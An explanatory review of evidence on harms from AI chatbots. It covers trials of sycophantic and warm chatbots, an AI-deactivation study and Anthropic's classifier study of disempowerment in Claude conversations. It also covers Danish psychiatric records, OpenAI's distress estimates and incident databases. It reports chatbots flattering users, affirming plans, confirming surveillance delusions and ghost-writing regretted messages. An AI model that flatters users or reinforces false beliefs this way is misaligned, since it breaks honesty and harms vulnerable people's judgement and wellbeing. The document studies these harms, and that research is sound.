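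Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested whether advice changes what people do with real money. Participants had a chance of winning £97 in a lottery and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the control group received no advice. After exclusions, 572 people remained, including the human advisers.

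Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It was also more sycophantic, affirming the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot may still have had an effect, since the data are consistent with average donations anywhere from about £10 lower to £1 higher than without advice.

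The content of the advice helps explain the result. When advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model directly 20 times how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity every time. A developer who relied on that question would have predicted very different advice from what users received.

The experiment took place in one sitting, so it could not measure delayed effects. Participants also already had a view on the decision, and their first choice strongly predicted their last. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do about a job or a marriage may be more open to persuasion. Still, the experiment is a reason not to read the 75.6% as the share of people whose behaviour the chatbot changed.

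### Three weeks of agreement

Cheng and colleagues showed that one sycophantic conversation can make people less willing to apologise, but they didn't test whether such effects last. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed people for three weeks. They recruited 1,400 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations each with a version of GPT-4o:

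- The sycophantic version supported the user's views.
- The neutral version set out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.
- The challenging version questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments.

The fourth group had no assigned conversations and only filled in surveys at the start and end. The researchers chose conversation topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. In the AI groups, 15.7% of people failed to complete all 12 sessions, and 10% of the no-AI group failed to complete both surveys. The analysis covers 1,364 people and adjusts statistically for missing answers.

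The table compares people who used the sycophantic version with those who used the neutral one. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the groups divided by how much individuals typically vary (the standard deviation):

| Outcome | Effect size | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to seek advice from AI relative to close friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
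| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |

On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the sycophantic chatbot would be the less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. If the effect is real, it is a good example of a diffuse harm, because nobody could notice it in their own life and only a comparison of groups could reveal it.

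The evidence for the satisfaction result is moderately strong. Ibrahim and colleagues named four main outcomes in advance, and only the inclination to seek advice from AI clearly changed. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Such measures deserve less confidence because a researcher who examines many outcomes will find some differences by chance, but the satisfaction result remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

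The researchers suggest that the sycophantic chatbot made other people seem less understanding by comparison. Users of the neutral version felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, with a gap of 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 among users of the sycophantic version. The sycophantic group also found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them, so ratings collected after each session would have favoured the version that left people less satisfied with their social lives.

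Users of the sycophantic version felt more certain of their own views than users of the challenging version, but not detectably more certain than users of the neutral one. Without the neutral group, researchers might have concluded that flattery makes people overconfident, when the challenges could equally have caused the difference by making people less certain.

### Attachment and memory

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager to form a relationship. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and gave half the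 participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. About 90% of those who signed up reached the final session.

The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimated difference from the colder versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. There was no clear effect on loneliness and social connection either. These results agree with the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this trial. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found no effect of sycophancy on general emotional well-being.

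Attachment did change, with users of the warmer versions rating their sadness about the week's conversations ending six points higher on a 100-point scale. They also found the chatbot 11 points more engaging in the first session, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to four. A developer that chose between the versions based on first impressions would overestimate how much users would like the warmer ones a month later.

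Over the month, 23% of participants grew sadder at parting from the chatbot while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues see this pattern as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that it appears in one extra person for every 23 who use a warmer version instead of a colder one. The pattern is based on ratings, not a diagnosis, so it is too early to count these people as harmed.

A chatbot's memory seems to matter less than its manner. Kirk and colleagues found that memory had no effect on emotional or social health. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, gave 992 people relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, some used one that had a summary of their answers to a long survey, and the control group used one with no personal information. Repeated use had more effect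 than personalisation on how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it, although personalisation did affect their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information.

The finding about repeated use is less certain than the one about personalisation. All three groups talked to a chatbot every day, so there was no comparison group to show how attitudes would have changed over the same five days without a chatbot.

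### Two weeks without an assistant

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned each person to stop for 14 days or, in the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked the most common assistants and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

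Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group. Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. The 14-day group also had more contact with people in person (0.18 standard deviations) and felt they had more social support (0.10). Their emotional state, wider psychological well-being and time spent working did not change detectably.

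Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so their reduced loneliness is unlikely to come mostly from giving up an artificial friend. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbots replace small requests for help that used to bring people into contact, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Someone who gets a good recipe from ChatGPT would not think to report the advice as harmful.

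The main weakness is dropout. By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the 14-day group had left, compared with 26% of the control group, perhaps because people in the 14-day group stood to earn an $80 bonus and those in the control group less than $6. The groups that remained may no longer have been comparable. Suppose the extra people who left the control group had become less lonely than those who stayed. If all results came from the final survey, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.7 standard deviations more to account for the whole effect:

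0.10 / (11.7 / 85.9) ≈ 0.7

Here 11.7 is the difference in dropout in percentage points, and 85.9 is the percentage of the 14-day group that remained. A gap of 0.7 is large, so dropout could explain part of the result but probably not all of it. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to account for uneven dropout and got similar estimates.

The effects of participants' expectations are harder to rule out. Participants knew they had given up AI, so some may have expected to feel less lonely or made an effort to see more people. People unwilling to go two weeks without a chatbot would not have signed up, though giving it up might change their lives the most.

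### What zero cases among 2,302 people would mean

Case reports are attempts to explain a severe harm after it has occurred, whereas trials test the effects of a possible cause. Most trials are too small for a rare harm to appear even once.

Suppose that none of the 2,302 people in Luettgau and colleagues' trial suffered a severe harm, such as a psychotic episode. The risk might still not be zero. If each person's risk is p, the chance that nobody is harmed is (1 − p)²³⁰². The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

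(1 − p)²³⁰² = 0.05

p ≈ 3 / 2,302 ≈ 1 in 770

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, so the same shortcut works for any large trial with no cases. At a risk of 1 in 770, a billion users would suffer about 1.3 million severe harms. But Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice, which would reduce the figure to about 260,000.

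These numbers are the highest risks that would be consistent with finding zero cases, and the real risk could be thousands of times lower. They also include people who would have suffered the same harm without the chatbot. But they apply only to people like the participants, having the same single conversation with a chatbot whose worst replies had been replaced. They don't cover much longer use, such as the 300 hours Allan Brooks spent with ChatGPT, which is as long as 900 of the trial's conversations.

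The calculation also assumes that researchers know what happened to everyone, but 112 people did not return for the second session, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire. Counting only the 2,190 who did return, the bound is 1 in 730.

Recruiting more people would lower the bound slowly. A trial would need 300,000 participants without a single case to lower it to 1 in 100,000. Some participants would fall ill anyway, so the trial would need a comparison with a control group, which takes far more people.

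Researchers often exclude vulnerable people from trials to protect them. Luettgau and colleagues do not mention such an exclusion, but they recruited from the general population and kept to one short, structured conversation partly for safety. People who join an online research panel and return on schedule may also be healthier than those who don't.

An average can hide harm to a small number of vulnerable participants. Kirk and colleagues' results for emotional health are compatible with an average loss of 0.05 standard deviations, which could mean that everyone felt very slightly worse, or that 5% of people dropped by a full standard deviation and the rest were unaffected. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether sycophancy had more effect on people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or greater trust in AI, and found no sign of it. They do not report the same check for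 people with a history of psychosis or mania, who may be at greater risk.

The other limit of these trials is their length. A follow-up after three weeks would have reached the man with the sore knee in April, when he was pleased with the ibuprofen, five months before his kidney trouble. It would also miss nearly all the cost of an expensive index fund.

### Compared with what?

Each of these trials measures a chatbot's effect relative to something else. Ben Tappin, who studies persuasion, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the choice of comparison can determine whether a chatbot looks harmful or helpful. He gives the example of a drug that works better than a placebo but no better than the existing treatment.

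He mainly challenges the claim that sycophantic advice is harmful. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that condemned the user's behaviour, but without a chatbot, most people thinking about a quarrel would talk to a partner or friend, or brood alone. A loyal friend might take their side even more firmly than the sycophantic chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues' work supports part of this criticism. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, they compared sycophantic with neutral AI after a single conversation about a conflict. The sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the experiments don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that some of the apparent damage from flattery could be an effect of the criticism that the other group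 received.

Tappin describes a loneliness experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the stranger did, while YouTube and solitary thought didn't. A chatbot company could cite this as proof that its product helps lonely people, but Zhao and colleagues' experiment seems to show the opposite. Both results may be right, because 15 minutes with a chatbot can be better than 15 minutes alone even if having one available all day leads people to see less of each other.

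Comparing users with people on a waiting list raises a similar problem. In a four-week trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for mental health treatment, patients' symptoms improved more than those of people waiting for access to it. Tappin points out that being on a waiting list may itself make people feel worse, which would make Therabot look more effective than it is. The comparison is still realistic for patients who face months of waiting for a therapist.

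Tappin cites experiments on factual questions in which chatbot users ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but no more accurate than people who searched the internet. Chatbots did better than expert-written material in some studies and worse in others. Bean and colleagues' study allows the same kind of comparison for symptoms, because most of its control group looked things up online.

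A trial's conclusion can depend on which comparison group is used. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed personal matters with the chatbot for a month had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They also had 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once, about 87% of whom returned for a follow-up survey about a month later. Compared with this group, people who discussed personal matters were no worse off, and those who discussed policy were better off by 0.09 standard deviations. The first result may therefore reflect a benefit from discussing policy rather than harm from discussing personal matters. However, the second comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

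Tappin argues that researchers should judge chatbots' effects on society by comparing them with what people would otherwise have done. This is right for that purpose, but other decisions need other comparisons. Suppose 50% of people make a good decision alone, 60% with a flattering chatbot and 70% with a frank one. The flattering chatbot is better than no chatbot, so banning it would leave people worse off. Its developer could still do more good by making it frank, and a court might find that a safer design would have prevented a particular loss. A comparison with neutral AI, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, is more useful to the developer than a comparison with no AI.

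The law can also leave the comparison undefined. Tappin notes that the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that lead people to a harmful decision they "would not have otherwise taken". As far as he can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means without AI, with a different version of the same AI or with some other source of information.

Researchers also know little about what chatbots replace. When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the responses mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 42.3% described little or no change. These figures suggest that people would not have taken many of their requests to a friend. But because the question was about social life, the answers can't show how many people used a search engine or went without help.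 The alternatives are also changing. Tappin suggests that once nearly everyone uses chatbots, friends may be less available because they are talking to chatbots too.

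## Searching chat logs and patient records for harm

Even a trial with 2,000 participants will usually miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000. Existing records cover far more people. Anthropic has searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of harm, and researchers in Denmark have searched 10.7 million psychiatric notes for mentions of chatbots. But the conversations rarely show what happened after the advice was given, and the notes don't show what a chatbot had told the patient.

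### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 without anyone reading them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that looked irrelevant, such as requests to fix computer code, and any in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these for severity and described what the user and the chatbot had done. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

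The researchers looked for disempowerment, which overlaps with harm but isn't the same. By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values. A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. The researchers call disempowerment "actualised" when the transcript contains evidence that the effect occurred.

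| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| User in a severely vulnerable state | 0.3% | 5,000 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,100 |
| Actualised distortion of beliefs | 0.048% | 700 |
| Actualised distortion of actions | 0.018% | 270 |
| Actualised distortion of value judgements | None found | 0 |

In one group of severe cases, Claude told users who believed they were under surveillance that the evidence was a "SMOKING GUN". In less extreme cases, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and said how many hours to wait before sending them.

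These averages understate the risk in conversations about personal advice. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, as did about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Some of what the study counts as potential disempowerment looks harmless. In one of its invented examples, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the chatbot to decide what to do. The study counts a reply as disempowering if it firmly tells the user to stop working and eat, but not if it gives much the same advice and adds that the user knows their own situation best. The figures for potential disempowerment are therefore a poor guide to how many people were harmed, and the actualised cases are more informative.

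### What a user has to say for a harm to count

An action counted as distorted only if the transcript showed that the user acted because of the chatbot's influence, and that the user regretted the action, resented it or recognised that it didn't reflect their own judgement. The classifier's instructions required an explicit causal link, so "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" would count, but "I made a terrible decision last week" would not. Plans didn't count, and the default answer was "unknown".

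The rule for beliefs was looser because users didn't have to regret anything. They only had to say that they had adopted a false belief, become surer of one, or acted on one. Most users who met this rule still believed what the chatbot had told them.

A strict rule for actions makes sense because people often tell a chatbot about bad decisions it didn't influence. But the rule excludes most delayed harms. Someone hurt by advice has little reason to tell the chatbot, and someone who dies can't. The rule might have found nothing in Bowen Wan's log. She often expressed concern about ChatGPT's plan while she followed it, but concern doesn't count as regret, and she never learned how the plan would end. The woman with the expensive index fund wouldn't count either, because she doesn't know she has lost anything.

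The rule also misses people who come back in a new chat. The study examined each conversation separately, so the chatbot's influence and the user's regret had to appear in the same one. For example, the rule would miss a man who asks in October whether to leave his job and writes in a new chat in December that he regrets taking the advice.

The man with the sore knee would probably have been screened out even earlier, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to discard factual and how-to questions, and his was both. If he had returned to the same chat in September to complain about his kidneys, his case might still not have counted, because the rules exclude technical advice that turns out to be wrong unless the decision involved the user's values.

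The harms that remain are mostly those that users notice quickly. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to partners, relatives and love interests, and many regretted it immediately. A message can start a quarrel within minutes, while the sender still has the conversation with Claude open. If 10% of people harmed by such messages returned to the conversation to say so, but only 0.1% of people harmed by pension advice did, 1,000 harms of each kind would appear in the study as 100 cases involving messages and one involving pension advice.

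Sharma and colleagues conclude that their figures are probably a lower bound. They likely did undercount harm in general, but false alarms could have inflated the count of the specific harms they looked for. Their analysis of action distortion covers 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential. If the classifier wrongly found a regretted action in 1% of them, those errors would account for about 130 of the 270 cases. They had little data for estimating the error rate. In 50 conversations labelled by humans, 74% of the severity ratings matched the human label exactly and 96% were within one level. But they had only a handful of examples of actualised harm, which they used to refine the classifier's instructions.

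The results also come from one company's chatbot. The researchers calculate that at these rates, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. They also calculate that there would be 18,000 regretted actions a day. But they expect rates to differ substantially between chatbots because the models behave differently and attract different users.

### A rising trend and favourable ratings

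Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers couldn't use them to look for a trend. The company keeps rated conversations for longer, so they used 563,612 that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Someone investigating a harm that took two years to appear would face the same problem, since the original conversation might survive only if the user had rated it or kept a copy.

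Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, especially after May 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out around then, but the increase took several months, which suggests the new models were not the only cause. Conversations about personal matters made up a growing share of the rated sample, but that can't explain the whole trend either, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to reveal their problems to Claude.

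Better models could also have changed who gives feedback. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month, of which 200 are disempowering and 3,000 are complaints about broken code. If a new model prevents 2,000 of the coding failures and users no longer rate those conversations, the disempowering share rises from 2% to 2.5%, even though the number of disempowering conversations is still 200.

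Across the whole sample, 79.8% of user ratings were positive, and the rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users' actions had actually been distorted, but the study's definition of those cases includes regret. Thumbs-down ratings therefore captured harm mainly after users had recognised it.

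This doesn't prove that people prefer disempowering advice, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The researchers therefore also tested a preference model, which developers train to predict which replies people will favour and then use to train chatbots. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to invite disempowering replies and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each one 32 times. Selecting the answers that the preference model rated highest barely changed how common disempowering replies were. The model was less biased towards such replies than users' raw ratings would suggest, but training a chatbot on its choices would do little to remove them.

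### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, of Aarhus University, instead searched the electronic patient records of the public psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between September 2022 and June 2025, these services saw 53,974 patients, and staff wrote 10,712,856 notes about them.

The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each, such as "chatbox" and "Chat GTP", after asking ChatGPT for likely misspellings. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients, or roughly one note in 59,000. Two researchers independently judged whether each note was compatible with a harmful effect on the patient's mental health, then settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that 38 patients had notes compatible with such an effect.

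Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The other categories, which included mania, compulsions and depression, each had fewer than five patients. To protect patients' identities, the team could not publish exact numbers for those categories or describe any of the 38 cases.

The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might have helped their mental health, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks. The researchers judged these cases from brief notes too, so the benefits are no better established than the harms.

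### Why the notes undercount harm

Staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so a note mentions one only if the patient or a clinician happened to bring it up and someone chose to record it. The search terms would also have missed any note that referred to the chatbot only as "an AI" or as Gemini.

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a German study of people seeking psychotherapy, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents had used chatbots for their mental health. Those surveys covered the general population or people who already used chatbots, and few estimates exist for psychiatric patients. But if only 10% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for any purpose, that would be about 5,400 people, and the 126 found in the notes would be 2% of them.

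In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg. He is probably right that there are many more, but the study can't show how many. The share of mentions that involve harm (38 of 126, or 30%) can't be applied to patients whose chatbot use went unrecorded, because a psychiatrist is more likely to write about a chatbot that features in a delusion than about one that helped with an everyday task. Mentions became more frequent over time, and Østergaard attributes part of the increase to growing awareness among staff.

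Patients may also mention a chatbot but not what they discussed with it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how patients use language models, notes that this happened in some reported cases.

A 2026 case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, recommends that clinicians ask which chatbots a patient uses, how often, for what purpose, and how that use affects their work and relationships. If clinicians asked every patient, they would also learn about those who used chatbots heavily and stayed well, whom the Danish search could rarely find. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee have run a similar keyword search of records up to April 2026, but limited it to patients with psychosis.

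### Why a mention doesn't prove cause

The Danish team counted a case if chatbot use *potentially* contributed to the patient's symptoms. Their examples included delusions about the chatbot itself. A patient who believes that ChatGPT is sending him secret messages would qualify, even though he might have had the same delusion about his radio twenty years ago. A patient who asked a chatbot about suicide methods would also qualify, even if the answer had no effect on what she did.

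Olsen and colleagues say the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, cites the study but states that chatbot use has "directly led to" worse mental health and suicides.

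A clinician who knows the patient can sometimes learn more about what caused the harm than a keyword search would reveal. In the case report on manic psychosis, the doctors concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors, along with the drugs the patient had taken, and not the primary cause. Although this judgement covers only one person and another doctor might weigh the factors differently, it draws on the patient's history and the order of events.

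### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, the figure that Sharma and colleagues cite, that would be about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The groups overlap, so these numbers can't be added together.

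These estimates date from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable. One difficulty is that a system looking for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. If the system detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, then:

flagged users = 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.03% ≈ 0.07%

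In this example, the system wrongly flags only three in 10,000 unaffected users, but more than 40% of the people it flags are unaffected.

Even a perfect count would measure only how common these signs are among users, not how much harm ChatGPT causes. Some people become psychotic or suicidal without ChatGPT, and any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them. If 0.06% of similar people would show the same signs in a typical week without ChatGPT, the excess is 0.01 percentage points, or 80,000 people. If that base rate is 0.08%, ChatGPT's users show the signs less often than similar people would without it. Nobody can look up the base rate, because the signs come from messages to ChatGPT, which non-users don't send. A higher rate among users could also mean that people in distress are more likely to seek out a chatbot.

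A weekly count mixes up how many people fall ill with how long they stay ill:

people ill in a given week ≈ new cases per week × average length of an episode in weeks

If ChatGPT lengthened the average episode from four weeks to six, the count would rise by half even if no more people fell ill. But someone who goes into hospital and stops using ChatGPT drops out of the count, so some of the worst outcomes would lower it.

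The Danish study found possible harm in 38 of 53,974 psychiatric patients over nearly three years, or 0.07%. This matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania only by coincidence, since OpenAI's figure is a share of ordinary users in a single week.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies in these conversations by an estimated 65% to 80%. Replies counted as undesirable if they didn't follow the company's own guidelines, which it had developed with clinicians. When clinicians themselves rated replies, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Better replies may well have helped people, but the figures don't measure how those people were a month later.

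### Linking conversations to medical records

Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them across several conversations. Researchers could learn more by also linking conversations to health records, with the users' consent. They could see, for example, that a patient asked a chatbot about stopping a drug in March, did not renew the prescription in April and went into hospital in May. Neither the patient nor the doctor would have to notice the connection, so such a study could include harms that never become complaints or case reports.

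The records would still need a comparison. One option is to compare each person with themselves at other times. Suppose 200 patients consent, each of whom relapsed once during a two-year period. Each used a chatbot heavily for 20 weeks and little or not at all for the other 84. If chatbot use made no difference, about 38 of the relapses would fall in the heavy weeks by chance. If 60 did, then:

relapse rate in heavy weeks / relapse rate in other weeks = (60 / 20) / (140 / 84) = 1.8

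By the relative-risk formula, heavy use would account for 44% of the relapses in those weeks if nothing else about the weeks mattered. This design removes confounding by anything that stays the same in a person's life, such as genes, childhood or a long-standing diagnosis, but not by changes such as a lost job or a missed prescription, which could lead to both heavy use and relapse.

The most serious problem is that a relapse often begins before anyone diagnoses it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on assessing chatbots' safety for mental health, describes risk building up over days or weeks, and lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as changes that may come before a crisis. Heavy use in the week before an admission could therefore be a cause of the illness or an early symptom of it. Researchers could leave out the last few weeks before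 each diagnosis, but they would then miss any harm the chatbot did quickly. It might help more to compare the conversations of patients who sent similarly worrying messages. If patients whose chatbot agreed with them relapsed more often than those whose chatbot urged them to see a doctor, illness alone would be a less convincing explanation.

Another option is to match heavy users with patients of the same age, diagnosis, medication and history of admissions who don't use chatbots. These patients would supply a base rate. Relapses are common among psychiatric patients, so the study would also need a more manageable number of people. Suppose 20% of patients with a history of psychosis relapse each year and heavy chatbot use raises this to 22%, a relative risk of 1.1. About 6,500 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For the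 rare illness in the general population, a trial would need more than six million people in each arm to detect the same relative risk.

However, this study would not assign people at random, as a trial does, so heavy users might be lonelier than their matches or more likely to skip their medicine. Either difference could easily produce a gap of two percentage points. Non-users will also become harder to find and less typical as more people adopt chatbots. Comparing heavy users with light ones would avoid part of that problem.

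### Consent and privacy

Linked records would be unusually sensitive. People tell chatbots things they have not told their doctors, and their conversations contain private information about partners, relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Removing names gives limited protection when a conversation describes someone's job, illness and divorce. The Danish team could not safely publish even short descriptions of its cases, and a chat log contains far more detail than a clinical note.

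Combining the data could also expose private information to whoever holds it. A chatbot company that received medical records would learn its users' diagnoses, and a hospital that received chat logs might find admissions of drug use or crime. Patients could reduce the risk from the company by downloading their own conversations and giving them directly to researchers, as participants in Moore and colleagues' chat-log study did. The company would then not need to know that they were patients. Researchers could also use software to extract a few facts from each conversation and then delete the text, but nobody could then check whether those facts were accurate. Anthropic's study had a similar limitation, and its researchers found during development that the summaries did not always match the conversations.

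Requiring consent can bias the sample, in addition to raising ethical problems. Only a third of the chatbot users in JUSTICE's survey agreed to share their conversations. A patient who believes that the authorities are watching him is especially likely to refuse, so a study of delusions could lose many of the most relevant participants. Someone having a psychotic episode may not be able to give valid consent. Asking again after recovery would help, but it would still exclude people who died or never recovered.

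At least one project plans to combine the two kinds of record. In January 2026, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) announced a study with Stanford University that would compare the chat logs of patients with mental illness with their mental health histories and treatment records. The study was due to launch later that year, and UCSF described it as one of the first of its kind. Researchers will learn more about cause if the study includes both patients who got worse and patients who used chatbots just as heavily but did not.

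## Incident databases and reporting rules

Journalists, regulators and researchers usually can't see chat logs or patient records, so they often look for examples of harm from AI in public incident databases. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Both depend mainly on news stories, so they rarely include harms that reporters never hear about.

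### How a news story becomes an incident

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a published account of a harm. Its editors decide whether the account alleges a harm or near miss involving an AI system, and group accounts of the same event under one number. A "report" in the database is therefore usually a news article, not a statement from a victim or a doctor. The editors don't require proof that AI caused the harm, and they mark the uncertainty with words such as "allegedly". In an entry on a 15-year-old in Argentina who reportedly discussed a planned school shooting with ChatGPT, they note that public reporting does not establish what ChatGPT answered.

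The OECD's monitor uses software to collect news stories and label them as incidents, where AI directly or indirectly led to harm, or hazards, where it could plausibly do so. The software also generates a summary and a reason for the label.

According to the OECD entry on Warren Tierney's late cancer diagnosis, using ChatGPT delayed the diagnosis, and the delay harmed his health. The entry first calls this "indirect harm" and then concludes that ChatGPT "directly contributed" to it. It lists the type of harm as physical injury.

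Neither step rests on medical evidence, and news coverage isn't enough to confirm or rule out either. The entry leaves out his wife's account of the reflux tablets and assumes that an earlier diagnosis would have helped him. The label may still be correct, because the OECD's definition includes indirect causes. But the only labels available are incident and hazard, and neither means that a harm occurred and AI may have contributed to it.

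Some entries are harder to defend. Nicholls and colleagues tested five chatbots on a simulated user with delusions, so the test had no victim. Yet OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) bases its label on the claim that the use of Grok "has directly led to harm". By the OECD's own definitions, the study describes a hazard. OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Induces Delusions and Dangerous Behavior in User* (2026) concerns Adam Hourican, a man in Northern Ireland who armed himself against imaginary threats. Its label rests on the news article's explicit description of how chatbots caused or contributed to harm, so the monitor's finding about cause can depend on a reporter's wording.

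People make the same mistake. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, Reiter says the Danish search of psychiatric notes found 38 cases where chatbot use caused harm, which is a stronger claim than the Danish researchers made.

### Which harms make the news

AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users*, a page that groups incidents by the people and companies involved, gives the number of reports on each:

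| Incident | Reports |
|---|---|
| Adam Raine's suicide, over which his parents sued OpenAI | 9 |
| Suicide of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon, over which his parents sued in California | 6 |
| The bromide poisoning | 5 |
| Couple stranded after a hike in Japan because ChatGPT gave the wrong ropeway hours | 3 |
| Jacob Irwin's hospitalisation after ChatGPT reportedly endorsed his theory of faster-than-light travel | 1 |
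| Wrong answers about British tax and savings | 1 |

Deaths and lawsuits get the most attention in these databases. A lawsuit gives reporters a defendant, a date and a document full of quotable chat messages. Tierney had no lawsuit, but he had kept a message calling cancer "highly unlikely", which gave newspapers a striking quotation. The stranded hikers have three times as many reports as the savings advice, which could have cost far more people money but has no identified victim. These counts measure press attention. An event needs only one article to enter a database, but someone who has lost £13,500 to fund fees over 30 years is unlikely to get even that.

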